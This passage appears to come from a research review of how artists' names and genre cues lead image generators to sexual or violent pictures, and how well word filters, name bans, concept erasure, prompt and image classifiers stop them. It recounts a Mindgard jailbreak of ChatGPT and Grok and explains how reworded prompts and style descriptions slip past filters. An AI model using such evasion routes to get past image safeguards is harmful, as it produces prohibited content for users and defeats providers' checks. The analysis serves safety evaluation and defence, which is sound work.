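Commercial services have had similar failures. Researchers at the security company Mindgard got ChatGPT and Grok to produce sexual and violent pictures from a prompt that requested neither, according to a June 2026 BBC report (carried by MyJoyOnline) and Axios' July article *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*. OpenAI said it had added safeguards against that type of prompt, but the researchers told the BBC that slightly different wording still worked. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt.

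These reports are relevant because the prompt left the subject open, as a painter's name alone would, and the models filled it in with prohibited content. But neither report isolates the effect of style cues. The journalists didn't publish the prompt, and neither they nor Mindgard attribute the pictures to an artist, genre or aesthetic. They also don't say how many attempts the pictures took, so the failure rate is unknown.

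### What each kind of evidence can establish about artists' names

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts collected for their unsafe results, such as I2P | That prompts with a certain name have produced prohibited images, and whether they do so repeatedly | How often the name does this in ordinary use |
| Unselected prompts, such as DiffusionDB | How common a name is, and which words people combine it with | Whether the name leads to prohibited images, unless someone labels the pictures more accurately |
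| Contests such as Adversarial Nibbler | That people reach sexual images with prompts that contain artists' names | Whether the images would have been different without the names |
| Comparisons of generators | Whether the same prompts are riskier on one model than another | How much of the difference comes from names |
| Automated searches and press reports | That current systems still fail on some harmless-looking prompts | How common the failures are, or which words cause them |

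Existing records could provide better causal evidence about the effect of artists' names than any of these studies did. People usually change a few words of a prompt and try again, and some of those changes must add or remove an artist's name. Wang and colleagues point out that DiffusionDB contains many prompts with only minor differences, which researchers could use to study the effect of single keywords. It also records the time, settings and random starting point for each picture, along with a code that identifies each user's prompts. Quaye and colleagues also published the prompts that contestants tried but didn't submit.

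A researcher could pick out pairs of prompts that differ only in an artist's name and use them in place of the specially written prompts in the test proposed earlier. The test would then cover the names people actually choose, in the kinds of prompts where they use them. The pairs would come from 2022 and 2023, but the researcher could also run them on a current open model.

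## Word filters and bans on artists' names

A provider can act against prohibited images without first working out how much artists' names contribute to them. The simplest measure is a word filter, which needs almost no computing power, stops a request before the generator draws anything, and treats the same prompt the same way every time. The argument for relying on one has three premises:

1. Unsafe images come from prompts with unsafe words.
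2. A provider can list those words.
3. Blocking them costs little.

All three are true to some extent, but style cues cause trouble for each.

### How loosely words predict pictures

Brack, Schramowski and Kersting (2023), in *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks*, checked I2P, the collection of prompts taken from Lexica, against a list of 800 banned words. Prompts that produced inappropriate images more often were generally more likely to contain a banned word, but the list would have blocked only 34% of the collection. The people who wrote the prompts had little reason to avoid explicit words, because the server they used had no prompt filter.

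Prompts that look unsafe can also produce safe pictures, as OpenAI found in 2023 when it built an image classifier for DALL·E 3. To label the training pictures as safe or unsafe, the company first ran their prompts through a text moderation tool, assuming that each picture would match its prompt. Some flagged prompts had produced safe pictures, and the wrong labels made the classifier worse. After OpenAI corrected the labels with a tool that scored the pictures themselves, the classifier's detection rate for sexual images in early users' data rose from 83.0% to 89.8%, and its false alarm rate on another test set fell from 16.9% to 9.6%. A word list is less sophisticated than the moderation tool and would probably have mislabeled even more pictures.

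### What the 800-word list missed

Brack and colleagues took their word list from a third-party website that attributed it to Midjourney, so it may not match the one the company used. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney now has an easy mode and a new AI moderation system*, Midjourney had also announced in May 2023, a few months before the paper appeared, that it was replacing word blocking with an AI system that reads words in context. Some keyword checks may have survived, since Midjourney still refused the word "nude" in Riccio and colleagues' 2024 test. The experiment is better read as a test of a long, realistic word list than as a test of Midjourney's actual defences.

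About 1,100 prompts, more than a third of those that passed the list, produced inappropriate pictures at least half the time. At ten pictures per prompt, the classifiers had flagged about 18,300 pictures across the whole of I2P. At least 5,500 of those came from the 1,100 prompts, so the list could have prevented at most 70% of the flagged pictures. It would have prevented more than 34%, the share of prompts it blocked, because those prompts were worse than average.

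The list did best on sexual content, where it blocked almost four times as large a share of the prompts as it did for hate. Brack and colleagues attribute this to the list's focus on sexual terms. They found several kinds of gaps, and some would be easier to close than others:

- **Other forms of a listed word.** The list often contained one form of a word but not a closely related one. Software that reduces words to their roots could catch many of these.
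- **Misspellings.** A filter can accept near matches, but the more tolerant it is, the more innocent words it will catch.
- **Related ideas.** The list might contain a word for an injury but none for the situations in which injuries usually happen. Many of those words are common in news, history and fiction.
- **Missing themes.** Several ordinary words for violence and crime were absent altogether. Adding them is easy, but it would block a lot of harmless prompts.

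Brack and colleagues conclude that a complete list is practically impossible and that a word filter can at best be the first step in a larger system. Schramowski and colleagues had also concluded from I2P that suppressing "bad" words is unreliable.

The figure of 1,100 needs qualification. More than 100 of these prompts involve public figures, mostly one politician, and many of the resulting pictures would be harmless if they showed someone else. The pictures came from Stable Diffusion and the list from a different service, so nobody observed how real users respond when the filter blocks a prompt. Some would give up, but others would reword the prompt, so the filter would stop fewer images than the test suggests.

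### The cost of blocking ordinary words

Filtering a short list of slurs and pornographic terms probably blocks few legitimate requests. The filter blocks more of them as a provider adds words to close the gaps, because the remaining words have more and more legitimate uses.

In early 2023, Midjourney banned medical words for the reproductive system, including "placenta" and "cervix", to stop people from making shocking or gory images. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023) calls the ban temporary and reports that some users who tried the words lost access for a limited time. Most of the words listed in the article concern women's bodies, so the ban would have hindered material on pregnancy or women's health far more than other medical illustration. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT's Jameel Clinic, considered the approach misguided and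 thought it could worsen existing inequalities, according to Community Jameel's *AI image generator Midjourney blocks porn by banning words*.

Midjourney also blocked the word "arrest" after fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest spread online, though The Decoder points out that the word has many legitimate uses. In *Strictness of censoring*, a post on Adobe's forum, Ungruntlebot (2023) complained that attempts to illustrate the Buddhist teaching that life is suffering produced useless pictures, apparently because "suffering" was a banned word. A request for chicken breast failed too. This is one user's account, and the user was guessing at the cause, as anyone must when a prompt is refused without an explanation.

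In its summary of a study on moderation in generative AI, the University of Chicago recommends that platforms publish their banned terms, explain their decisions, and replace some refusals with warnings. Publishing a list would help Ungruntlebot, but it would also help people who want to get around the filter. That seems a poor reason to keep the list secret if unofficial copies are already circulating, as they were for Midjourney.

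How much over-blocking costs in total depends on what people ask for. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares the image tool's automatic checks on their own with the same checks plus refusals by the chat model, which can turn down a request before drawing starts:

| Test prompts | Safe outcomes, without and with chat refusals | Acceptable requests wrongly refused, without and with chat refusals |
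|---|---|---|
| Written by red-teamers | 95.5% → 97.1% | 5.9% → 14.4% |
| Based on real-world use | 92.9% → 93.2% | 0.4% → 0.7% |

The extra refusals more than doubled the share of acceptable requests that the system turned down among the red-teamers' prompts, many of which were probably borderline. They had little effect on more typical prompts, where they also added little safety. Unlike a chat model, a word list can't consider the whole request, so an equally strict one would probably refuse more acceptable requests. Medical illustrators, figure painters and others who work with the human body are likely to see error rates closer to the first row than the second.

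### Artists' names among the prompts that passed

A style cue gets past a word filter because the filter checks for words that describe prohibited content, and a painter's name refers to a person. Extending the filter to cover root forms, near matches or more violent words would not catch the name.

Brack and colleagues report that certain artists' names recurred among the prompts that passed, and that these artists commonly make work that people might consider unsafe in other contexts. One prompt contained only a medium and an artist's name, and the vast majority of its pictures showed naked women. Nothing else in the prompt could explain the nudity, but such a prompt can't show entanglement. The researchers add that these names can bring in the same content in longer prompts. That would be better evidence of entanglement, but they give no rates.

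The prompts for the paper's two examples of unexpectedly disturbing pictures also included artists' names. One prompt asked for an everyday food and the other for a new version of a famous painting, each in the style of artists who mostly worked with fantastic or nightmarish subjects. These examples are useful because evidence that names can lead to horror as well as nudity is scarce, but a disturbing picture doesn't have to contain gore. Brack and colleagues thought the Adversarial Nibbler contest would probably not have counted such pictures as unsafe.

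Schramowski and colleagues' count of frequent words could easily have missed this pattern. If 60 artists' names each appeared in ten of the 4,703 prompts, no single name would rank among the common words, but together the names could appear in up to 600 prompts.

The recurrence is still weak evidence that the names caused the images. Artists' names were common in Stable Diffusion prompts of that period, so some would recur in almost any sample of 1,100. Brack and colleagues don't report whether the same names were rarer among the prompts that passed the list and produced mostly harmless pictures. That comparison would be easy, because both I2P and the 1,100 prompts are public.

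### Adding the names to the list

If painters' names lead to nudity and a word filter misses them, an obvious response is to add the names to the filter's blocklist. A full name is more specific than a word like "suffering" or "arrest", so blocking it will rarely affect a prompt about something else. The provider can add a name within minutes of discovering a problem, whereas retraining a model takes much longer. Users who want the painter's colours or brushwork can describe them instead.

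The ban also blocks fewer acceptable pictures when the model draws nudes more often for the banned name. If 77% of the pictures for a name are nudes, as in the earlier example of a 10% name at a guidance scale of 3, refusing 1,000 requests prevents 770 nudes and blocks 230 other pictures. Most of those requests would have failed at the image check anyway. If only 10% of the pictures are nudes, the same ban prevents 100 nudes and blocks 900 acceptable pictures. A good image check could prevent nearly as many nudes while letting most of the other pictures through.

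Banning artists' names is difficult in practice because there are so many of them. In McCormack and colleagues' 2023 sample from Midjourney, no artist's name appeared in more than 0.51% of the prompts that mentioned anyone, so a ban on 100 artists would have affected at most 51% of those prompts, and probably far fewer. A safety ban needs to cover only the names that lead to prohibited content, but someone has to find them, and they can change with the model, as in the low-poly example. After changing models, a provider could still be blocking a name that no longer leads to prohibited content.

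Genres and movements are even harder to ban, because no general-purpose service could refuse, for example, every request for fantasy. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) reports that prompts with science fiction or fantasy settings weakened the video generator's safeguards against sexual content before the company added protections.

A description can also replace a name. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 4o image generation Hitting the "content policies" restrictions on literally EVERYTHING*, a user who couldn't get a picture in a living photographer's style was advised to describe the look in photographic terms. OpenAI illustrates the same idea in its DALL·E 3 documentation with two prompts for a colourful, abstract cat, identical except that one describes the cat as Picasso-inspired.

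Replacing a banned artist's name with a description of the style could be an advantage for safety, although people often treat it as proof that name bans are useless. A description of light and brushwork may reproduce much of the style without the painter's usual subjects, which gives a better result to users who never wanted nudity. Users who do want it may find a description that brings it back, and the ban can do little to prevent that.

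It is harder to avoid blocking legitimate work. Art students learn by imitating painters, and teachers may want to show how two painters would have treated the same scene. A simple name filter would also stop prompts about the artist, such as requests for a portrait of the painter or a poster for an exhibition. Riccio and colleagues recorded refusals for Modigliani's *Reclining Nude* in their test, and a ban on his name would extend them to his portraits of clothed people.

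Either banning artists' names or leaving them unbanned could harm the artists. If a service responds to a name with a warning about sexual content, it implies that the artist's work is pornographic. This would most affect artists whose main subject was the naked body, including some who are important to gay art history. A living artist might be unable to use their own name in a tool they work with. Publishing the list of banned names, as the University of Chicago's summary recommends for banned terms in general, would make the stigma worse.

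But an artist whose name reliably produces nudes also has a problem if the name isn't banned. Sites such as Lexica display pictures together with their prompts, so the name can become attached to many sexual images that the artist had nothing to do with. Some living artists would surely prefer a block. According to the GPT-4o addendum, OpenAI already lets public figures opt out of having its image tool depict them, and giving artists a similar choice would be fairer than deciding for them. Dead artists can't choose, and their estates may disagree with the museums and scholars who study their work.

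On balance, a name ban makes sense as a temporary fix for a few names that a provider has tested on its current model and found to produce prohibited images most of the time. The provider should attribute the refusal to the tool's limitations, not the artist's work, and retest the names whenever the model changes. A permanent ban on every painter of nudes would have much greater drawbacks and still not cover prompts that use genres, aesthetics or descriptions instead of names.

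### Rules against imitating living artists

Some services already refuse artists' names for a different reason. Many artists object to machines that produce work in their style without consent, possibly after training on their pictures. Copyright generally protects particular works rather than styles, so these rules often go further than the law clearly requires.

OpenAI has changed how it handles requests for a living artist's style. In October 2023, it made DALL·E 3 refuse them and kept a blocklist of living artists' names. For Sora in December 2024, it rewrote such prompts instead. The Sora system card acknowledges a "very long tradition" of building on other artists' styles, but calls the rewriting a conservative approach while the company learned how artists used the tool. OpenAI returned to refusals with 4o image generation in March 2025 and gave much the same reason.

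OpenAI's 2025 rule covered only "individual living artists", so studio styles remained available, according to Axios' *ChatGPT's new image generator blurs copyright lines* (2025). The reporter also made pictures in the styles of Van Gogh and Keith Haring, who are dead. The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles* reported that some requests for one studio's style led to copyright warnings, while others produced the picture. It suggested that the language model might be producing these warnings without a rule requiring them.

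eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* reports, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI applied the same protections to its second video model. By March 2026, the company was also blocking attempts to make music that imitates living artists, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), though it closed the Sora product on April 26. The system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and ChatGPT Images 2.5, from April and September 2026, have no section on artists' styles. The refusals may well continue under another policy, so this doesn't show that OpenAI has dropped the rule.

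Adobe has a stricter rule for people who submit AI-generated work to its stock library. Its *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, updated in June 2026, prohibits artists' names in prompts, titles and keywords, with no exception for dead artists. It also prohibits the names of creative works and phrases such as "in the style of" and "inspired by". The policy applies only to pictures submitted for sale, so it doesn't stop anyone from making them. Adobe may also have to trust contributors about prompts they wrote in other companies' tools.

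A rule against imitation and a ban made for safety would treat the same requests differently:

| Request | Rule on living artists | Safety ban on names |
|---|---|---|
| Style of a long-dead painter of nudes | Allows it | Blocks it |
| Style of a living landscape painter | Blocks it | Allows it |
| A description that reproduces a living artist's style without the name | Fails, because the imitation still happens | Succeeds if the nudity is gone |

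A rule on living artists can reduce nudity by accident, since some of their names have led to it, but OpenAI's rule would not have covered the nineteenth-century painter in the low-poly case. If a current service refuses a living artist's name, the refusal may have nothing to do with nudity, so the names of long-dead painters give testers a clearer test of its safeguards against prohibited images.

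## Safeguards in the training data, the model and the finished image

Unlike a word filter, safeguards that act on the training pictures, the model, the meaning of the whole prompt or the finished image don't need to find a forbidden word. They can still fail if their designers used such words to define the unwanted content, or if the model can't separate that content from the style. Most of the tests described here used 2022 versions of Stable Diffusion, so they are better evidence of how the methods behave than of how well current services perform.

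### Filtering the training pictures

A model is less likely to associate a painter's name with nudity if its training data contains no nudes captioned with that name. Stable Diffusion 2's developers used a classifier to remove sexual pictures from their training data, then trained a new image-generating network on the rest.

The text encoder was trained on unfiltered data, so it could still link a painter's name to nudity. It had learned to give similar numbers to a picture and its caption. If many captions with the painter's name belonged to nudes, the name's numbers may be close to those for words such as "nude". The drawing network can then learn what such numbers stand for from any nudes that got through the filter, whoever painted them. The name could then produce nudity even if the filter had removed every nude captioned with it.

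When Schramowski and colleagues ran their I2P prompts on version 2.0, the classifiers flagged 40% of its pictures as inappropriate, about the same as the 39% for version 1.4. The share fell from 35% to 29% for sexual prompts but hardly changed for violent ones (43% and 44%), as expected, since the filter targeted sexual material. In their test with country names, nudity fell much further, from about 36% to 12%. That test counted only exposed genitals, while the I2P figures include anything the broader Q16 classifier flagged, so the filter may have removed more nudity than the I2P result suggests.

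Later studies also found that the benefit depends on the prompts. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compared version 2.1 with version 1.4 (NSFW stands for "not safe for work"). Version 2.1 produced 12% fewer nudes from the I2P prompts but 5% more from a smaller collection of Lexica prompts, in which art-related wording is typical. Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PromptSafe*, found that the share of unsafe images fell from 73% to 49% for a set of sexual prompts from I2P but rose from 28% to 34% for violent prompts. The filter clearly helped with some nudity, but there is little sign that it helped with gore, and the Lexica result casts doubt on whether it did much about style cues.

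Schramowski and colleagues argue against removing all inappropriate pictures from the training data. Their safety method uses what the model has learned about unsafe content to steer a picture away from it during generation. A model trained without any such pictures couldn't recognise the content as it formed, so removing them all would disable the safeguard.

Steering would be unnecessary if filtering left a model unable to draw nudes, but the same researchers found that their method worked about as well on a filtered model. At the method's strongest setting, 5% of version 2.0's pictures from sexual prompts were still flagged, compared with 6% for version 1.4. Version 2.0 isn't a clean test, though, because its filter let some nudity through and its encoder still retained the concept. The argument for steering gets some support from the training experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, in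 which a model trained without any flagged pictures still produced unsafe ones about a sixth of the time. Filtering alone won't be enough, and later safeguards may need some information about what to avoid.

Removing all nudity from the training data would also remove much of European figure painting, even for adults who want it. A milder option is to rewrite the captions to mention the nudity, so that the model could associate it with a word such as "nude" instead of the painter's name. This should weaken the name's link to nudity while keeping the paintings, but it would need testing.

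### Steering the picture as it forms

Safe Latent Diffusion, the method that Schramowski and colleagues developed, leaves the model unchanged and alters the guidance formula. It adds a third prediction to the usual two. For this one, the network receives a written description of unsafe content in place of the prompt. The description lists terms such as nudity, blood and cruelty. The formula becomes

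guided prediction = unconditioned prediction + s × (conditioned prediction − unconditioned prediction − γ)

where

γ = μ × (unsafe prediction − unconditioned prediction)

The strength μ can differ for every value in the picture. It is zero where the conditioned prediction exceeds the unsafe one by at least a small threshold. Elsewhere it grows with the difference between the two predictions, multiplied by a safety scale, and is capped to prevent visible flaws.

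In the earlier example, the network predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.3 with one, and guidance at s = 7 raises the result to 0.9. If the prompt contains a painter's name, the description of unsafe content gives 0.31, and μ reaches its cap of 1, then γ is 0.11 and the guided prediction is 0.2 + 7 × (0.1 − 0.11) = 0.13. This is slightly below the unprompted prediction of 0.2, so the correction has more than cancelled the name's effect.

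At another point in the picture, the name might again raise the prediction from 0.2 to 0.3 while the unsafe description leaves it at 0.2. With a threshold of 0.01, μ is zero and the result stays at 0.9. The method can therefore suppress bare skin and keep the brushwork, as long as the two affect different values. If they affect the same values, some of the painter's style will probably disappear too. It doesn't matter whether the prompt contains an unsafe word, because the software compares predictions.

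The researchers offered four settings. As the strength increased, the share of I2P pictures that the classifiers flagged fell from 39% to 29%, 19%, 13% and 9%, and most of that last 9% were probably false alarms. For sexual prompts, the weakest setting reduced the share from 35% to 23% and the strongest to 6%. The strongest setting starts the correction at once, while the weaker ones start later, after 15 of about 50 steps in the weakest case, so that the composition has time to form.

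The weakest setting usually removes superficial blood but not severe injuries. It may also leave nudity in oil paintings, so it doesn't help someone who named a painter for the colours and didn't expect a nude. The researchers saw nude figures given something like a bikini at the medium setting and something closer to a dress at the two strongest.

In the country-name test, the method cut Japan's share of nudes from over 75% to 12%, close to the new average of about 9%. But country names that had produced more nudity before still tended to produce more afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.52. By analogy, a painter's name strongly linked to nudity would probably remain riskier than other names.

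Other researchers have had mixed results with the method. Chen and colleagues wrote their own description of the unwanted content, and the strongest setting removed 92% of unsafe pictures across four prompt collections. When Jing and colleagues tested the method on sexual prompts, it reduced the share of unsafe pictures only from 73% to 45%. The two teams used different prompts and image classifiers, so it's hard to say which figure is more typical.

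The method is slower because the network makes three predictions per step instead of two. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a picture took about 3.7 seconds, compared with about 2.7 for a model that needed no correction. The original description is broad enough to include suffering and weapons, so a strong setting could also alter a battle scene or a martyrdom that the provider's rules allow. A provider can shorten the description, which may need only a few words for a style cue that mainly produces nudity.

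### Erasing a concept from the model

Concept erasure trains the model to avoid the content, so that nobody has to correct each picture. One widely used method, called ESD, keeps a frozen copy of the original model. For the word to be erased, it trains the new model towards

target = unconditioned prediction − η × (conditioned prediction − unconditioned prediction)

where η sets the strength. If the original model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.3 for "nudity", the target at η = 1 is 0.1. The new model learns to move away from nudity by as much as the old one moved towards it.

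UCE reaches the same goal by editing the part of the drawing network that reads the prompt, so that "nudity" has the same effect as an empty prompt. AdvUnlearn instead retrains the text encoder and includes difficult prompts in the training. MACE and SalUn also use example pictures in training.

Most of these methods define their target with words, so it matters how much erasing one word also suppresses related content. Chen and colleagues tested this with negative prompting, a simpler technique in which the software steers away from a chosen word during sampling without changing the model. They found that a broad word covered narrower ones much better than the reverse. Steering away from "nudity" removed the unsafe content from 80% of the pictures for "sex", 100% for "seductive" and 60% for "genitalia", while steering away from "seductive" removed it from only 20% of the pictures for "nudity".

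The results for gore were less predictable. Steering away from "violence" removed the content from 89% of the pictures for "corpse" but only 39% of those for "blood", and steering away from "horror" removed it from 5% of those for "human flesh". The percentages suggest that each result is based on about 20 pictures or fewer. The test used only words that name the content, not painters' names or art movements.

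The same researchers' tests of actual erasure methods on collected prompts provide better evidence. Most of the I2P prompts probably contain none of the erased words, since two-thirds of the collection passed even the 800-word filter. The table shows how much each method reduced the number of nude or horrific pictures compared with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. A negative number means the retrained model produced more of them.

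| Method | Nudity, I2P | Nudity, Lexica | Horror, I2P |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 8% | −1% | 10% |
| UCE | 65% | 61% | 5% |
| ESD (the "u" variant) | 64% | 62% | 2% |
| MACE | 65% | 50% | −14% |
| AdvUnlearn | 72% | 72% | 45% |
| SalUn | 81% | 84% | 36% |

Several methods removed well over half the nudity, including in pictures made from the Lexica prompts. Erasing words for nakedness therefore affects at least some pictures whose prompts don't use those words. Chen and colleagues didn't report prompts with artists' names separately, so the results don't show how far the effect extends to them.

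SPM's low scores follow from its design. It compares a prompt's meaning with that of the erased word and intervenes less when the two are far apart. This protects unrelated pictures, but it works poorly against a painter's name, which may be far from "nudity" in meaning and still produce nude images.

Horror was difficult for every retraining method. Chen and colleagues suggest that nudity and violence usually involve concrete things such as body parts or blood, while horror often depends on mood. This weakness matters for style cues because horror is also a genre. A developer who erased it thoroughly would remove legitimate horror images, when the aim was only to keep gore out of them.

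Erasing several kinds of content at once can also be less effective. When Chen and colleagues used one set of words for nudity, violence and horror, the same variant of ESD reduced unsafe pictures from I2P by only 6% and UCE by 23%, but AdvUnlearn reduced them by 71%.

### What erasure does to harmless pictures

Developers usually check for side effects with automatic scores of general picture quality and of how well the picture matches the prompt. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue that these scores miss a lot of damage. They used a stricter test, TIFA, in which an AI model looks at pictures made from 4,081 harmless prompts and answers 25,829 questions about whether they show the right things, such as two vases or a yellow beak.

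They also measured how often each model produced nudity from I2P's sexual prompts. All the models are versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Model | TIFA score | Unsafe rate on sexual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 76.3 | 34.3% |
| RECE | 74.8 | 6.0% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 73.9 | 20.8% |
| DES | 71.6 | 1.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 63.1 | 1.1% |
| MACE | 62.6 | 6.3% |
| Safe-CLIP | 60.1 | 24.0% |
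| SAGE (the researchers' own method) | 75.4 | 1.2% |

Methods that lose more accuracy aren't always safer. Safe-CLIP lost the most accuracy and still produced nudity 24% of the time, while DES and AdvUnlearn were almost equally safe but more than eight points apart in accuracy. A poor method can be worse at both, so damage to harmless pictures doesn't show that a safeguard is working.

Yousaf and colleagues trace much of the damage to the text encoder. They measured how widely the numbers for different prompts spread out:

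spread = average of ‖z − z̄‖²

where z is the list of numbers for one prompt and z̄ is the average over all prompts. Under DES, the spread shrank to 0.80 of its original value, and under AdvUnlearn to about 0.72. The prompts that had been each other's closest neighbours also changed. When different prompts become more alike to the encoder, the drawing network has less information for telling them apart. Within DES, the categories whose spread shrank most also lost the most accuracy, and food did worst, falling by 13 points.

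SAGE builds on DES by adding two training terms, one that penalises a loss of spread and one that preserves the similarities between neighbouring prompts. It recovered most of the lost accuracy without becoming noticeably less safe, which supports the explanation. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, however, accuracy fell by 3.4 points and the unsafe rate on I2P's sexual prompts was still 6.0%, so SAGE's success on one model may not carry over fully to another.

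TIFA's questions cover objects, counts, colours and materials, but not artists' styles, which seem vulnerable to the same problem. A painter's name is useful only if the encoder distinguishes it from the names of similar painters, and retraining that draws prompts together could blur the distinction. The names most closely linked with nudity would probably be affected most, because they start nearest to the content the developer wants to remove.

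In one side experiment, Yousaf and colleagues preserved the similarities between neighbouring prompts in the most direct way. The average unsafe rate over five test sets was 4.3%, compared with 1.1% for their final version. They attribute the higher rate to links to nudity within the original similarities. The similarities that make a painter's style recognisable may also lead the model to generate nudes.

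Erasure can also affect the human figure. Chen and colleagues compared how much each method reduced exposed breasts, buttocks and genitals with how much it reduced other visible parts such as feet, armpits and bellies. Even the most selective method, Safe Latent Diffusion at its medium setting, reduced the intimate parts by only 12 percentage points more than the others. SalUn reduced the intimate parts by 6 points less than the others. It had learned from unsafe pictures, and the researchers think it came to associate the whole body with nudity. Despite its high score in the earlier table, SalUn is therefore less useful to anyone who draws dancers or swimmers.

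### Judging what a prompt means

A classifier can check the whole prompt before the generator draws anything. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) builds one on Stable Diffusion's own text encoder. The encoder adds a marker to the end of every prompt, and the researchers found that the 768 numbers representing this marker summarise the prompt's content. A small neural network turns them into a safety score between 0 and 1, and the system treats prompts scoring 0.5 or less as unsafe.

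This approach suits style cues in principle, because if the encoder associates a painter's name with nudity, that association may appear in the numbers the classifier reads, even though the name looks innocent.

The classifier missed 5.48% of I2P's sexual prompts, while general text moderation tools from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon missed 82% to 91%. It missed 6.44% on FLUX.1, a newer generator with two text encoders.

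Those figures count every I2P prompt as unsafe, although many of the resulting pictures are harmless. In Schramowski and colleagues' test of Stable Diffusion 1.4, only 35% of the pictures from the sexual prompts were inappropriate. Even if a check that refuses about 95% of these prompts stopped every inappropriate picture, at least three in five of the pictures it blocked would be acceptable. The figures also make the general moderation tools look worse than they are, because they treat it as a mistake to let through a prompt that gives a harmless picture.

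SafeGuider had low false alarm rates of 0.70% and 0.15% on two sets of harmless prompts, but both sets consist of ordinary image captions, such as a description of a woman on a pavement. Many of the unsafe prompts, by contrast, came from people who make AI art, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell captions from art prompts. If so, it could wrongly flag a large share of harmless requests that name a painter, and tests on captions wouldn't reveal the problem.

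When SafeGuider considers a prompt unsafe, it can try removing words until the safety score rises to 0.8, keeping as close as possible to the original meaning, instead of refusing the prompt. On I2P's sexual prompts, this reduced exposed nudity by 83%. If a painter's name caused the low score, though, SafeGuider would probably remove the name, and the user would get a safe picture without the painter's style.

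PromptSafe, the system that Jing and colleagues developed, doesn't make a yes-or-no decision. The researchers had a language model rewrite 572 unsafe prompts into safe ones and used the pairs to learn a correction, which the system adds to the user's prompt in numerical form. A separate classifier estimates the risk γ of each prompt, from 0 to 1 (this γ has nothing to do with the one in Safe Latent Diffusion), and the system multiplies the correction by that number:

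applied correction = γ × full correction

The average risk estimate was 0.99 for the harmful test prompts and 0.07 for the harmless captions, so a typical harmless caption receives about 7% of the correction. The system reduced the share of unsafe pictures from 38.19% to 2.36%, and pictures from harmless captions matched their prompts almost as well as before.

This design could fail on style cues. If the classifier rates a painter's name as low risk, the correction will be weak even when the prompt leads to a prohibited image. If it rates the name as high risk, the correction may alter a harmless landscape in that painter's style. The classifier judged 93% of the harmless captions correctly, but Jing and colleagues don't report its accuracy on prompts with artists' names.

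Their experiments also show why the correction should not be applied at full strength to everything. When they trained a version to put almost all the weight on safety, only 1% of pictures from sexual prompts were unsafe, but the score for how well pictures matched their prompts fell from above 26 to about 20. That is a large drop, since many of the damaged models in Yousaf and colleagues' study still scored 22 to 25.

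### Inspecting the finished image

An output classifier has a clear advantage with style cues because it checks the finished image, where nudity is equally visible whether the user typed "nude" or a painter's name. It also doesn't need to block the painter's clothed figures or landscapes.

How well this works depends heavily on the classifier. Chen and colleagues compared the results of several classifiers with the labels that three people had given pictures for nudity, violence and horror. The best was a model that answers questions about pictures, such as whether a picture shows a distorted face. It found 95% of the pictures labelled as horror. A classifier based on CLIP found 48%, and one that other researchers had designed to detect unsafe images found 16%.

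The last of these was still 74% accurate on horror. Most of the pictures showed no horror, so a classifier that never flagged anything would also have been right more than 70% of the time. The share of bad pictures that a safeguard catches and the share of good ones that it withholds are both more useful measures than accuracy.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, reached an accuracy of 91.8% across 14 kinds of content with a fairly small AI model that examines images. They told the model what specifically to look for in each picture, based on notes that people had written after viewing pictures from the same prompt. A provider wouldn't have such notes for a new request. It could instead ask the model about nudity and severe injuries every time, but the accuracy might be lower.

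Their test prompts also differ from ordinary style cues because a language model edited them to make the risky meaning clearer. The result is good evidence that a classifier works better when it is given a specific target. It is weaker evidence on whether a classifier can distinguish a permitted painted nude from a prohibited picture, and Chen and colleagues found that abstract and artistic content was one reason classifiers and people disagreed.

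A provider that knows from testing that a painter's name tends to produce nude images can keep accepting the name and have the image classifier check those images specifically for nudity. Unlike a ban on the name, this lets users request the painter's other subjects.

### What providers deploy in 2026

Large services combine several of these safeguards. Google says it filters its training data, and OpenAI says it checks both the request and the finished image. Neither company reports how well these safeguards handle artists' names.

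OpenAI's April 2026 figures for ChatGPT Images 2.0 show why two checks help. In the ordinary mode, the prompt check missed 22.8% of the images that broke the rules and the image check missed 12.7%. Both checks missed the same image 3.9% of the time, so they mostly fail on different images. If their mistakes were unrelated, the overlap would be 2.9% (0.228 × 0.127).

Style cues could take away much of that benefit. At OpenAI's measured rates, about 39 of 1,000 rule-breaking images would get past both checks. If all 1,000 came from prompts that used painters' names, and the prompt check caught none of them, about 127 would get through. This assumes the image check does as well on paintings as on the rest of OpenAI's test pictures, but the company hasn't reported whether it does.

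### The safeguards compared

The measured effects in this table come from different prompts and classifiers, so they can't rank the safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it inspects or changes | Measured effect | Cost to legitimate art |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filter (Stable Diffusion 2) | Pictures, before training | Inappropriate pictures from sexual prompts fell from 35% to 29%, with no clear gain on violence | Can remove painted nudes along with pornography, for every user |
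| Safe Latent Diffusion | Predictions, at each step of drawing | Inappropriate pictures fell from 39% to 29% at the weakest setting and 9% at the strongest | Low at the weakest setting, which may leave painted nudes alone; strong settings may alter permitted nudes and battle scenes |
| Concept erasure | The trained model | 8% to 81% fewer nudes from I2P prompts; weak on horror | Some methods damage harmless pictures and clothed figures; effect on styles not measured |
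| SafeGuider | The encoder's summary of the prompt | Missed 5.48% of sexual prompts | Under 1% false alarms on captions, unknown for art prompts; may remove the artist's name |
| PromptSafe | The prompt's estimated risk, which sets the size of a correction | Unsafe pictures fell from 38.19% to 2.36% | Misjudged 7% of harmless captions; unknown for art prompts |
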